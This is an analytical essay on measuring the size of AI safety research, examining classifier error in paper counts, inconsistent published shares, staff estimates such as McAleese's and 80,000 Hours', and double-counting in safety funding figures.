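A classifier that seems accurate can still overstate the share of AI papers that are about safety. Suppose the true share is 2%, and the classifier catches 90% of safety papers and wrongly flags 2% of the others. Out of 10,000 papers, 200 are about safety and the classifier finds 180 of them. It also flags 196 of the other 9,800. The measured share is then 3.8%, nearly double the true one, and more than half of the 376 flagged papers aren't about safety.

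The measured share is

m = st + f(1 − t)

where t is the true share, s is the proportion of safety papers caught and f is the proportion of other papers wrongly flagged. When t is small, almost all papers are "other papers", so even a small f adds a lot. Someone who knows both error rates can work backwards with t = (m − f)/(s − f).

These errors can also distort growth. If the true share doubles from 2% to 4%, the measured share rises by only 47%, from 3.8% to 5.5%. If the true share instead stays at 2% but safety vocabulary becomes more common in ordinary papers, raising f from 1% to 2%, the measured share still rises from 2.8% to 3.8%.

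ETO's test scores don't show how large the problem is in its own count. The published scores imply that about 31% of the test articles were about safety, and that the classifier wrongly flagged about 13% of the rest. If it made mistakes at that rate on all AI articles, it would flag more than 13% of them as safety research. It flagged only about 3%, so it must wrongly flag a much smaller share of ordinary articles, most of which are presumably easier to tell apart from safety research than the test articles were. But the precision of 73.1% was measured on a test set where safety articles were common, and it may not hold across all AI articles, where they are rare.

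The measured share of 3% and ETO's recall of 79.8% still give a rough range for the true share. It is 3.8% if the classifier never flags an ordinary article by mistake, 2.5% if it flags 1% of them, and 1.3% if it flags 2%. The safety share by ETO's definition is small in every case, but the figures aren't precise enough to distinguish, say, 2% from 3%.

In the conference study, the language model flagged only nine of the 2,701 papers from 2019, whereas a false-positive rate of 2% would have led it to flag at least 50. Even if all nine were mistakes, the rate that year was no more than about 0.3%, and a constant error of that size would explain very little of the 8.3% in 2026. The rate could have grown, though, since many more papers now are about language models and discuss alignment or harmful outputs in passing.

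### Why the shares don't form a trend

Each published count covers different papers and defines safety in its own way, so the rise in the published shares from 2% to 8% over a few years may not reflect real growth in safety's share of AI research.

| Count | Papers covered | Years | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO, first edition | AI articles in English | 2017–2022 | Safety, broadly defined | 2% |
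| ETO, newest edition | AI articles in English | 2019–2024 | Safety, broadly defined | About 3% |
| Conference study | Three conferences | 2019–2026 | Frontier risks and misalignment | 4.2% |
| Conference study, latest year | ICLR and ICML | 2026 | Frontier risks and misalignment | 8.3% |
| Stanford HAI | Four general conferences | 2025 | Responsible AI | 7.6–8% |
| Strauss and colleagues | Generative AI papers from six universities | January 2020 to March 2025 | Safety and reliability | 12% |
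| Strauss and colleagues | Generative AI papers from five companies | January 2020 to March 2025 | Safety and reliability | 16% |

Even ETO's successive editions are inconsistent with each other. The first edition gave 40% of about 30,000 safety articles to American authors, or roughly 12,000. The second gave them 30% of about 45,000, or 13,500. The newest gives them 11,829. Moving the window from 2018–2023 to 2019–2024 drops 2018 and adds 2024, and American output grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024, so the American count should have risen, but it fell by about 1,700. ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* explains that ETO changed its data on authors' organisations and countries between the two editions, which is the likely cause of the fall. A reader comparing the editions would see an American decline that probably never happened.

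Stanford HAI's country figures have a similar jump. The United States fell from 788 responsible-AI papers in 2024 to 394 in 2025, while China rose from 322 to 812. Stanford HAI notes that China also leads in AI publications overall, which may explain why China is ahead but not why American output would halve in a year.

The counts conflict most on ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. The conference study shows safety growing 25-fold there, while Stanford HAI shows responsible AI holding steady at about 8%. Both could be right if most responsible-AI papers in 2019 were about fairness, privacy or explanation, and safety papers have since taken up part of their share. The keyword search may also miss newer kinds of safety research. In 2025 the conference study found 744 safety papers at three conferences, while Stanford HAI found 641 on security and safety at six. Part of that gap is probably because the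 conference study counts interpretability as safety, while Stanford HAI has a separate topic for transparency and explainability.

Combining one source's count of safety papers with another's count of all AI papers is also unsafe. Stanford HAI uses a different database and classifier from ETO's for its separate count of all AI publications, and it dates each paper by its latest version. A preprint from 2022 that a journal published in 2024 would be counted under 2022 by ETO and under 2024 by Stanford HAI.

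The conference study is the best of these sources for measuring a trend, because its team applied one definition and one classifier to the same conferences throughout. It covers only papers those conferences accepted, so its trend may not match the rest of AI research.

### Papers from the companies

Two studies look at what the leading AI companies publish. Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, collected 59 OpenAI blog posts from 2016 to 2025, 86 Anthropic posts from 2021 to 2025, and 233 Google DeepMind papers from 2023 onwards. Finke had a language model estimate, from the title alone, the probability that each item was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke then rounded each safety probability to yes or no and fitted a curve over time for each company.

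Anthropic's safety share clearly fell over the period, OpenAI's rose, and DeepMind's rose slightly. This surprised Finke, because people in the field generally regard Anthropic as the company most committed to safety. Finke suggested that Anthropic's product and capabilities staff might have started publishing more.

A commenter on Finke's post noted that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate alignment site, which Finke had not searched. If Anthropic moved safety posts there during the period, its share would have fallen in Finke's data even if its research had stayed the same. The samples are also small, averaging fewer than 20 Anthropic posts a year, and the companies' 90% confidence intervals overlap or nearly do. Finke also warned against comparing DeepMind with the others, because listing a paper in an index takes less effort than putting a post on a company's website.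 The post is useful mainly for showing how much the results depend on which web pages someone searches.

Strauss and colleagues did a broader count, covering papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and from universities including Stanford, MIT and Carnegie Mellon. They counted work on making models safer or more reliable, both before and after release. With credit split among authors, safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' generative AI papers and 12% of the universities'.

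By this measure, the companies devote a larger share of their published research to safety than the universities do. But Strauss and colleagues found that the companies concentrated on alignment and on testing, mostly before release. Only 4% of company papers, and 6% of university papers, dealt with areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion or hallucination. Six company papers covered behavioural problems such as sycophancy and persuasion, and none covered addiction or users forming relationships with chatbots. Strauss and colleagues think commercial incentives partly explain this, since a company has little reason to publicise harm from a product it sells.

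Their data also have gaps. They took most papers from OpenAlex, an open research database that had no Anthropic papers, so they collected Anthropic's and OpenAI's research from the companies' websites. They did not do the same for Meta. ETO also relies on scholarly databases, which can easily miss research that a company publishes only on its own site. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is among ETO's top ten companies for safety articles.

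### From papers to effort

Safety's share of papers equals its share of research effort only if safety and capabilities researchers publish equally often and their papers take the same amount of work. Neither condition is likely to hold at a frontier company.

Companies have a commercial reason to withhold capabilities results. According to Investing.com's *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had imposed a six-month embargo on certain papers and required several approvals before publication. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) says the newspaper cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists. Consistent with this account, Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that public research on generative AI declined across many institutions between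 2023 and 2024, with an especially steep fall at DeepMind. They suggest competition and DeepMind's growing role in product development as possible reasons.

Withholding capabilities papers makes a company look more focused on safety. Harbour AI, the invented company, publishes 12 safety papers and 18 others, a safety share of 40%. If it withheld half of the others, the share would rise to 57%, even though no staff had moved to safety work.

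Companies may hold back safety findings too. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* relayed claims from the same investigation that DeepMind had blocked research that showed weaker performance by Google's models or exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. Some of that research would count as safety work under a broad definition. Finke also mentioned safety researchers at DeepMind who found it harder to get resources or permission to publish.

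Commenters on Finke's post disagreed with Finke about how much this matters. One argued that frontier companies rarely share research that improves their best models, while many still publish commercially useful safety work, so the safety share of work on those models can't be measured from public data. The same commenter added that DeepMind does a lot of science that it is free to publish, which makes its safety share look smaller than its rivals'. Finke expected successful capabilities results to come out after about six months. Withholding would then mainly distort the latest figures, whereas the distortion would be permanent if the commenter is right. The reports about DeepMind support the commenter on motive, but a six-month embargo also roughly matches the delay Finke expected.

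On balance, selective publication probably makes safety a larger share of companies' published papers than of their research. The evidence for this is mostly testimony, and outsiders cannot count the unpublished papers.

A different problem with the worldwide counts is that they give very little weight to the few companies that build the most capable models, whether or not those companies publish. The ten companies with the most AI articles in ETO's list account for at most about 28,000 of roughly 1.8 million articles, or 1.5%. If they had published twice as much capabilities research, the worldwide safety share would barely have changed.

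Much safety research never reaches a conference or journal either. According to the conference study, workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts make up a large part of the field. That may be why the study found so few papers on control, which is research on limiting the damage an AI system could do even if it tried to cause harm. Arb Research includes blog posts in its review of technical safety work, but says the review mostly captures problems on which someone could already write a paper. Conference counts therefore understate how much safety research exists. The effect on the safety share is less clear, because capabilities researchers also publish outside conferences or not at all.

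Papers also differ greatly in influence, and counting citations is one way to adjust for this. Doing so raises safety's share of AI research. ETO found that safety articles from 2018 to 2023 had 28 citations on average, compared with 16 for all AI articles, so if safety made up 2% of articles, it received about 3.5% of citations. Counting citations also raises companies' share. In the data from Strauss and colleagues, the five companies wrote 30% of the generative AI papers and received 60% of the citations.

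A few papers can dominate such figures. Strauss and colleagues noticed that their data seemed to lack the full version of a well-known OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions. That paper had about 13,000 citations, compared with 17,709 for all the OpenAI research they counted.

Citations measure attention, though, and a paper that took few resources but has a good idea can attract more of it than one that took a year of careful testing. None of these counts weights papers by the staff time or computing power used to produce them. Finke suggested weighting by the number of authors, which would distinguish a large team's project from one person's blog post but would still treat someone who spent a week on a paper the same as someone who spent a year.

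## Counting people

Counts of papers leave out the staff time behind them, which volunteers have tried to estimate directly. Stephen McAleese, who produced the best-known estimate, put the field at about 1,100 full-time equivalents (FTE) in 2025, with 600 in technical work and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy, compared with about 300 and 100 in 2022. His 2022 post, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, defined AI safety as work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, which excludes work on problems such as bias and the safety of self-driving cars.

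### How the estimate is built

McAleese found organisations for the 2025 estimate by searching the web, partly with Google's Gemini Deep Research tool. He estimated each one's FTE from its team page, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and described the final figure as an intuitive guess. These guesses added up to 645 technical FTE at 70 organisations, or 620 without three that had closed, and 489 non-technical FTE at 45 organisations. He later revised the totals to 604 technical and 500 non-technical FTE.

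This method works well for a ten-person charity that names its staff online, but much less well for a company with thousands of employees. For the big companies, McAleese used research agendas and publications to estimate the size of the teams that work full time on technical safety or interpretability. His estimates were 40 FTE at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. Together these 90 FTE make up about 15% of the technical total. One commenter thought DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40 people. McAleese accepted that his company figures might be too low, and that many other employees might do some safety work.

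The OpenAI figure is especially doubtful. McAleese counted 20 technical safety researchers there in 2022, so the team would have shrunk by a quarter while OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025. That is possible, but he also changed his method. For 2022 he sorted OpenAI's publications by hand and counted the people named on the safety papers. This includes people who helped with a single paper and misses people who never publish.

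The 2022 post also gave a 95% range for each organisation, such as 5 to 50 for OpenAI and 5 to 60 for DeepMind. Its range for all technical researchers, 99 to 558, adds up the low ends and the high ends separately, which would be right only if every guess were wrong in the same direction. If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel out and the range would be roughly 200 to 375. Some errors are probably shared, because a definition that is too strict lowers every figure, so the real uncertainty is somewhere between the two. The 2025 lists give no ranges.

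McAleese also fitted a curve to the technical data and estimated that FTE grew 21% a year. But he had no staff figures for earlier years, so he assumed that every organisation had always been its present size. He therefore counted 30 safety researchers at DeepMind in 2010, the year it began. In 2022 he had instead assumed that staff numbers rose steadily from zero, which gave growth of 28% a year.

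The assumption greatly affects the estimated growth rate. Suppose a field has two groups, one founded in 2015 and the other in 2020, and each has ten people in 2025. If both were always that size, the field grew from 10 to 20 people between 2015 and 2025, or 7% a year. If each started with one person, the field grew from 1 to 20, or 35% a year. McAleese agreed that his model's figure of about 50 people for 2015 was too high after a commenter remembered at most 30 doing this work that year.

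### Growth in the field and growth in the list

Comparing McAleese's two totals avoids the problem of guessing past staff numbers. Technical FTE rose from 277 to 620, or 31% a year, and non-technical FTE from 86 to 489, or 78% a year. However, the lists also changed. Matching the non-technical organisations by name shows where the extra 403 FTE came from:

| Source of the change | FTE |
|---|---|
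| Organisations on both lists | +90 |
| Organisations or branches that began in 2023 or later | +195 |
| Organisations that existed in 2022 but weren't on that year's list | +128 |
| "Other" people in 2022, with no matching entry in 2025 | −10 |
| Total | +403 |

Nearly a third of the increase comes from organisations that McAleese could have listed in 2022, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute. Some of them have probably grown since, so not all of the 128 is a change of scope. The 195 is better evidence of growth because it includes 85 FTE at government bodies in the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States that didn't exist when he made his first count.

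Even the organisations on both lists are hard to compare. McAleese first listed 10 non-technical researchers at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge research centre, in 2022. He cut this to 4 after a commenter pointed out that, of the five people on the relevant web page, one was already listed under another organisation and another didn't seem to work on safety. In 2025 he listed 25. Someone who works at the centre replied that perhaps a quarter of that, or about 6, was relevant to the risks McAleese had in mind.

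Two changes in the technical list affect apparent growth in opposite directions. The largest entry in 2022 was "Other", with 80 independent researchers, students and trainees, and the 2025 list has no such entry. Without it, the 2022 total would be 197, and growth would look faster. But about 140 of the 2025 FTE are at groups that existed in 2022 and had no entry of their own then, which makes growth look faster than it was. The field has clearly grown, but these lists can't show whether it grew by 20% or 40% a year.

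### The people the lists miss

A commenter from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group in Berkeley, argued that McAleese had counted only people at AI safety organisations. Many academics work on safety without using the label or belonging to such a group. The commenter also pointed out that several Chinese groups were missing, and put their own centre's technical staff at about 18 FTE, compared with McAleese's 10. McAleese agreed that he was using staff at safety organisations as a stand-in for the whole field. He had also overcounted by listing the research group Apart twice, once with 10 FTE and once with 40.

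Another commenter noticed that McAleese's 2025 figures for past years were consistently higher than his 2022 figures for the same years. The commenter reasoned that if McAleese keeps finding people he had missed, the true current total is probably 50% to 100% higher than his latest estimate, or 900 to 1,200 technical FTE. But his assumption that each organisation was always its present size also raises the figures for past years, which weakens this inference.

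Hilton's (2023) estimate for 80,000 Hours, *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, provides better evidence of an undercount. It combines three estimates. The first used the AI Watch database, the second adapted a method by the researcher Gavin Leech that includes a share of academic research, and the third adjusted McAleese's 2022 figures.

| Estimate | Technical FTE | Governance and strategy FTE |
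|---|---|---|
| AI Watch | 196 | 151 |
| Leech's method | 580 | 100 |
| McAleese's figures | 267 | 81 |
| Geometric mean | 312 | 107 |

The geometric mean of three numbers is the cube root of their product, and one high number raises it less than it would raise an ordinary average. The two means add up to 419, which Hilton rounded to 400, with a 90% range of 200 to 1,000. For technical researchers, the estimate that includes academia is two to three times as high as the others. This fits the conference study's finding that only 16% of safety papers in 2026 had a visible link to an established safety organisation or funder.

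Hilton's total replaced an earlier figure of 300, and Hilton attributed the change to better estimating, not growth. The total is partly based on McAleese's figures, so its rough agreement with McAleese's total of about 400 isn't independent confirmation. Hilton spent about two days on the estimate and thought more work wouldn't change anyone's decisions, because the field would look small either way. That is reasonable for someone choosing a career, but less helpful for anyone who wants to know whether the field grew last year.

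No full count for 2026 seems to exist. *Safety Research & Resources*, a wiki page, repeats McAleese's 2025 totals. It also quotes an 80,000 Hours estimate that "several thousand people" work on major AI risks, including those at large companies and universities. That estimate covers a wider set of people than McAleese's totals, but it suggests that the total could depend a lot on whether academics and company staff are counted.

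*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, by Arb Research, estimates full-time equivalents (FTE) for each line of research instead of each organisation. This can include people at organisations not labelled as safety organisations. However, someone who works on three topics may appear under all three, and a list of names doesn't show how much time each person spends. For example, the names under one kind of interpretability research include Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the philosopher David Chalmers.

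### How 300 people moved into the labs

The State of AI Report's staffing figures changed meaning as people copied them. In the summary of the 2021 edition, Benaich and Hogarth wrote that fewer than 50 researchers worked full time on AI safety at the major labs. On a later slide, they wrote that fewer than 100 worked on alignment at seven leading organisations. Both figures could be right, because the seven included university groups as well as companies. They based the larger figure on their own research and noted that it covered only long-term alignment, not safety work on nearer-term problems.

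The State of AI Report 2022 gives an estimate of 300 full-time AI safety researchers across all types of employer. But on the launch page, Benaich and Hogarth described all 300 as working "at large AI labs" and compared them with the under 100 in the previous edition. Readers would naturally conclude that safety staff at the labs had more than tripled in a year.

State of AI (2022) took its figure of about 300 from 80,000 Hours, according to the source notes for its slides. The figure was an earlier estimate by Hilton, who had spent three or four hours on it. It covered everyone in the world working directly on existential risk from AI, about a third of whom worked on strategy, governance or advocacy. McAleese's count, published two weeks before the report, also gave about 300, but for technical researchers only, and the match was a coincidence.

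| Where the figure appeared | Figure | Whom it covered |
|---|---|---|
| State of AI 2021, summary | Fewer than 50 | Full-time safety researchers at the major labs |
| State of AI 2021, later slide | Fewer than 100 | Alignment researchers at seven companies and university groups |
| 80,000 Hours, 2022 | 300 | Everyone working directly on existential risk from AI |
| State of AI 2022, slide | 300 | Full-time AI safety researchers |
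| State of AI 2022, launch page | 300 | Safety researchers at large AI labs |

McAleese's 2022 list allows a rough correction. It counts 55 technical researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic combined, compared with fewer than 50 at the major labs in 2021. Its seven largest named organisations total 112, compared with fewer than 100 at seven organisations the year before. By either comparison, nearly all of the apparent growth came from a change in scope. The labs may still have grown, since the ranges for the three companies total 15 to 150, but even 150 is only half of what the launch page claimed.

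On the report's current web page for that edition, Benaich and Hogarth mention a larger research community and don't repeat the 300.

### Who counts as a researcher

Suppose four people do work related to AI safety. An engineer at a large company spends a third of her time on it. A trust-and-safety moderator reviews flagged conversations and suspends accounts. A doctoral student is writing a thesis on alignment, and a fellow is spending three months in a training programme for new safety researchers. The table shows how each person would probably be counted in the published figures.

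| Person | McAleese, 2022 | McAleese, 2025 | 80,000 Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | One third in principle | Out | One third, if the work targets existential risk |
| Moderator | Out | Out | Out |
| Doctoral student | In, under "Other" | In, if the research group is on the list | In, if already doing research |
| Fellow | In, under "Other" | Unclear | Out, if still mainly learning |

How a count treats engineers probably matters most inside the companies. McAleese has said that his 2025 count would miss researchers who divide their time between safety and other work. If 300 people at one large company each spent a third of their time on safety, they would add 100 FTE, more than he recorded at all four companies together. Hilton's rule includes such time but excludes engineers who build general AI systems that safety researchers use. According to Benaich, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's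 chief scientist, was spending half his time on safety research in 2022. He would count as one person in a headcount, as half in FTE, and not at all in a count of full-time researchers.

Searching by job title can misclassify moderators. A company might reasonably include them in its safety staff because they protect users, but moderation isn't research. If a moderator began studying which kinds of misuse the company's filters miss, that part of the job would count as safety research under a broad definition, though the job title might stay the same.

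Doctoral students are often a university group's main researchers, so a count that excludes them would miss much of the academic work. Including them requires deciding when a student stops learning the field and starts contributing to it. Any cutoff will be somewhat arbitrary, but a count should at least use the same one every year.

How fellows are counted could change the total more than how any other group is counted. Technical safety fellowships were on course to graduate roughly 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026. If each fellow worked full time for three months, they would add 500 to 625 FTE over the year, about as much as McAleese's total for the whole technical field. They would add more than 2,000 to a headcount. A count taken on a single day would depend heavily on whether the summer programmes were running.

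Fellows are also easy to count twice. The first version of McAleese's 2022 list had one entry for people who posted on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion, and another for the training programme SERI MATS. A commenter pointed out that many of the forum's leading writers already worked at listed organisations, and that some of the programme's mentors and fellows also wrote on the forum. McAleese then looked up the writers one by one and merged the groups into "Other".

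### Job titles and online profiles

McAleese ranked his 2022 sources from most to least reliable: web pages that list all of an organisation's researchers, answers from people who work there, publications, and LinkedIn's estimates of staff numbers.

Even a good team page takes some interpretation. When McAleese checked the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, another Cambridge institute, he found three full-time researchers and four research affiliates. Affiliates often have their main job elsewhere, so if he had counted all seven, he would probably have counted some people twice.

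LinkedIn profiles are worse evidence because people write their own and may not update them when they change jobs. Job titles also vary between companies. Many researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have the title "member of technical staff", whether they work on safety or on making models more capable. A search for "safety" would miss the safety researchers among them and include content moderators. Databases of people have similar faults. Hilton warned that AI Watch might lack some organisations, list some people more than once and include others who had left the field.

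A rise in safety titles can also come from relabelling. If the invented company Harbour AI renamed its ten-person testing group "AI safety", its safety staff would appear to grow by ten. Profiles are more useful for tracing named people between employers, because the researcher can check each move against publications and announcements.

### Closures and departures

News coverage often treats the end of a safety team as a measure of how much safety research a company does. In May 2024 OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, which it had created less than a year earlier to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had just left. OpenAI moved the remaining members into its other research groups, and Leike joined Anthropic the same month to continue similar work.

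After the closure, OpenAI no longer had a separate team devoted to the problem, with its own leaders and a public commitment to protect its work. That loss may well have mattered more than the number of people involved. But the closure alone didn't show how many members stopped doing safety research. Counting them would require a list of the team and a record of what each person did afterwards.

Suppose Harbour closes a safety team of six full-time people. Two move to product teams and spend half their time on safety, two join another company's safety team, one starts a safety nonprofit, and one takes a capabilities job. The number of people in Harbour's safety team falls from six to zero. The safety research done at Harbour falls from six full-time equivalents (FTE) to one, and the worldwide total falls by two. A journalist could therefore report a loss of six people, a regulator a loss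 of five FTE, and a volunteer counting the field a loss of two FTE.

McAleese's 2025 list includes three closures from 2024: the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, the technical work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and an alignment group at New York University. They account for all 25 FTE that he removed from the active total. But MIRI also appears on his non-technical list, with 5 FTE in advocacy starting in 2024. Part of its apparent closure was therefore a move from technical research to advocacy, which reduced the amount of technical research more than the size of the whole field.

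Counting new organisations can overstate growth in the number of people working on AI safety. The Centre for the Governance of AI, for example, began inside the Future of Humanity Institute and later became independent. This added an organisation but not necessarily any people.

Departures are even harder to quantify. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that safety researchers had publicly left OpenAI and Anthropic within a week of each other in February 2026. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September over fears that AI could cause human extinction. It describes Coxon as an AI researcher, which could mean the job was in safety or in capabilities. If it was in capabilities, the resignation didn't change the number of safety researchers at Anthropic and slightly raised their share of its research staff.

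People who leave in protest make the news, but quiet departures and replacement hires usually don't. A safety team of 100 people with 15% annual turnover would lose someone about every three and a half weeks, even while growing. Several resignations close together could be a warning, especially if the researchers give similar reasons, but they are better evidence of what insiders think than of how many people remain.

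People who leave an organisation can also add to the field. The 2021 State of AI slides reported that a group from OpenAI had founded Anthropic, that Paul Christiano had left OpenAI to create the Alignment Research Center, and that Buck Shlegeris, formerly of MIRI, had started Redwood Research. McAleese estimated that these three organisations had 54 technical safety FTE between them by 2025. A count of departures in 2021 would have recorded these moves only as losses, though nobody knows how many people the founders would have recruited if they had stayed.

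### Safety staff as a share of all staff

Calculating the share of AI researchers who work on safety also requires a count of capabilities researchers, which depends heavily on who is included. In 2022 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, put that count at more than 100,000, according to McAleese's *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*. 300 safety researchers would be about 0.3% of that number. McAleese thought the true number was far lower, because he would include only people who advance the state of the art.

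The State of AI Report compared the same 300 safety researchers with researchers at the main machine-learning conferences and found a thirtyfold gap, which would make safety about 3% of the total. Its source notes include a short script that collects authors' names from the conference schedules and removes duplicates. This method counts anyone with a single paper as a full researcher, while the safety figure covers only full-time work, so the comparison makes safety look smaller than it was. The conference count also misses company researchers who don't publish, which has the opposite effect.

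Growth rates are also hard to compare. One commenter on McAleese's 2025 estimate thought capabilities research was growing by 30% to 40% a year, faster than McAleese's 21% for technical safety. The commenter relied on company staff numbers and on the number of machine-learning papers, which had roughly doubled every two years. But the 21% comes from the model that assumes each organisation has had its present number of staff since it began, which makes growth look slower. McAleese's two totals imply 31%, so the choice of method could explain the whole gap.

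Companies would be the best place to make the comparison, since they know what all their staff do. In 2021 Benaich and Hogarth estimated that 42% of Anthropic's staff worked on long-term alignment. By 2025 Arb Research put the safety team below 5% of staff at every company in its table. A safety team can grow while its share of staff falls. If a company grew from 50 employees to 3,000 and its safety team from 21 to 140, the team would be almost seven times as large, but its share of staff would fall from 42% to under 5%. Neither figure measures the share of research effort, because both totals include salespeople and lawyers and leave out the AI agents that now do part of the research.

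## Money outside the companies

Published totals for "AI safety funding" draw on four kinds of money: grants from donors, the yearly budgets of independent research organisations, public money for government institutes, and venture investment in firms that sell safety products. Adding all four gives a meaningless total. A donor's grant to a research organisation is counted again in that organisation's budget, and venture investors seek a profit from firms that may spend the money on a sales team. None of the four includes what the frontier companies spend on their own safety research.

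### Grants

Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has directed about $336 million to AI safety research since 2017, or 30% to 40% of all tracked funding, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a post critical of the field's dependence on the foundation. Those percentages imply total tracked funding of $840 million to $1.1 billion.

The $336 million looks low for a total that runs to the present. It averages about $37 million a year from 2017 to 2025. But when Open Philanthropy invited grant applications in early 2025, in *A Call for AI Safety Research*, it expected to spend about $40 million in five months on that programme alone, with more available if enough good applications came in. Either its giving has risen steeply or the $336 million leaves out recent years.

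The foundation's public list of grants is better evidence because it gives each grant's recipient, amount and purpose. In 2025 Open Philanthropy gave $2,995,207 to the Centre for the Governance of AI for general support and $5,423,018 to the University of Oxford for its AI Governance Initiative. It files both under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", along with $20,000 in hackathon prizes and $70,000 to Epoch AI for improving FrontierMath, a benchmark that tests models' capabilities with very hard mathematics problems. Donors worried about AI have good reason to want capabilities measured, but few paper counts would class the benchmark as safety research. The category's total therefore covers the foundation's spending on AI risk, which is broader than safety research.

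Other donors fund an even wider range of work. EA Crux Project's *Longtermist Funders*, a page on a machine-written wiki, lists $135 million in commitments across two Schmidt Sciences programmes, AI2050 and AI Safety Science. AI2050 supports research on making AI benefit society, so a large share of the $135 million may have little to do with safety. The page also puts the Long-Term Future Fund's grants since 2017 at an estimated $20 million, about half of it for AI safety.

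Donors can also fail to pay. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimates that the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 ended about $32 million a year in AI safety grants. Anyone who had recorded future FTX grants as income would have had to remove them.

### Counting the same money twice

Suppose a foundation promises a small research group $10 million over five years and pays the first $2 million in 2025. It also gives $1 million to a regranting fund, which collects money from donors and chooses projects to support. The fund passes the full $1 million to the same group, and the group spends all $3 million that year. Someone who collects every published figure could record $15 million:

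| Published figure | Amount recorded | New money for research in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation's five-year pledge to the group | $10 million | $2 million |
| Foundation's grant to the regranting fund | $1 million | $1 million |
| Fund's grant to the group | $1 million | None |
| Group's budget for 2025 | $3 million | None |
| Total | $15 million | $3 million |

Of the extra $12 million, $8 million comes from recording the whole pledge in one year, $1 million from counting the regrant twice, and $3 million from adding the group's budget to the grants that paid for it. Counting only what research organisations spend would avoid all three errors, as long as they don't pay one another. It takes longer, though, because nonprofits often publish their accounts a year or more after spending the money.

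It is easy to overestimate research spending from funding announcements. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, the research nonprofit FAR.AI reported the commitments it had won during 2025. Commitments can cover several years, so the total may be much larger than FAR.AI's spending that year. The money will support "field-building" as well as research. FAR.AI lists Coefficient Giving and CSET among its main supporters, but they are not fully independent sources. Coefficient Giving is CSET's main funder, so some of CSET's contribution may be Coefficient Giving's money.

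The AI Safety Fund also supports FAR.AI. *The case for independent AI safety funding* says an industry collaboration announced $10 million for the fund as part of the Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' joint body. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* later reported more than $5 million in grants to 11 recipients, including the nonprofit Apollo Research. Someone adding up funding could mistakenly count the same money three times, as company giving, as a grant from the fund and as part of Apollo's budget.

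Even the size of a regranting programme's budget can be hard to establish. Longterm Wiki ran an automated check on a claim that a 2025 programme called AI Safety Regranting had $2.25 million. The check found 13 people with money to give away, whose budgets add up to $1.75 million (the wiki's own sum is $5,000 lower). The $500,000 difference could be for running costs, a reserve or people who hadn't yet joined, or it could be a mistake.

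### The $133 million comparison

The best-known figure for independent organisations' budgets comes from the State of AI Report. Announcing the 2025 edition that October, Air Street Press (2025), the newsletter of Benaich's venture firm, claimed that "all 11 major US safety orgs" would spend $133 million that year, less than frontier labs "burn in a day". The announcement does not name the eleven organisations or give a source for the total.

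The $133 million total would give each of the eleven major organisations about $12 million on average. Which ones count as major is a matter of judgement. McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* lists 70 technical safety organisations worldwide. At least nine active American ones outside the companies were founded from 2018 to 2022 alone, including Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and a group at MIT. The eleven may not include university groups, because their money is part of university budgets. If FAR.AI is among the eleven and its $30 million in commitments is counted as one year's spending, that money would make up nearly a quarter of the total.

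The launch post also left out the word "collectively" from the other half of the comparison. In the report's summary, Benaich compared the safety organisations' annual budgets with what leading labs "collectively" spend in a day. Without that word, readers could easily think that each lab spends $133 million a day.

$133 million a day is about $48.5 billion a year. Whether the labs spent that much in 2025 depends on which labs and costs are counted. EA Crux Project's *Frontier Lab Cost Structure* estimates that Google DeepMind cost roughly $8 billion to $12 billion that year. Four companies that each cost $12 billion would still fall slightly short of $48.5 billion. The estimate is rough, but DeepMind's real costs would have to be about four times the upper figure for the claim to be true of it alone.

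Revenue provides a second check on the figure of $133 million a day. Benaich puts the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at about $30 billion a year at the start of 2026, or $82 million a day, and it was presumably lower for most of 2025. Both companies can spend more than they earn, but to spend $133 million a day between them, they would have had to exceed even their early-2026 revenue by about 60%.

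The companies' research costs are lower than their total costs because they also pay to serve customers. If half of DeepMind's spending went on research, it would spend $133 million on research in 8 to 12 days. Investors usually use "burn" to mean the cash a company loses after counting its revenue, and the claim is even harder to defend under that definition.

The claim is much easier to defend if it includes capital spending, which pays for things that last for years, such as chips and data centres. The wiki's page on DeepMind's costs lists $75 billion in planned capital spending for 2025 by Alphabet, Google's parent. EA Crux Project's *Pre-TAI Capital Deployment* puts the combined plans of Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta and Oracle at $355 billion to $400 billion, with 50% to 80% for AI.

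| Measure for 2025 | Amount a year | Amount a day | Time to spend $133 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, estimated costs | $8–12 billion | $22–33 million | 4–6 days |
| Alphabet, planned capital spending | $75 billion | $205 million | About 16 hours |
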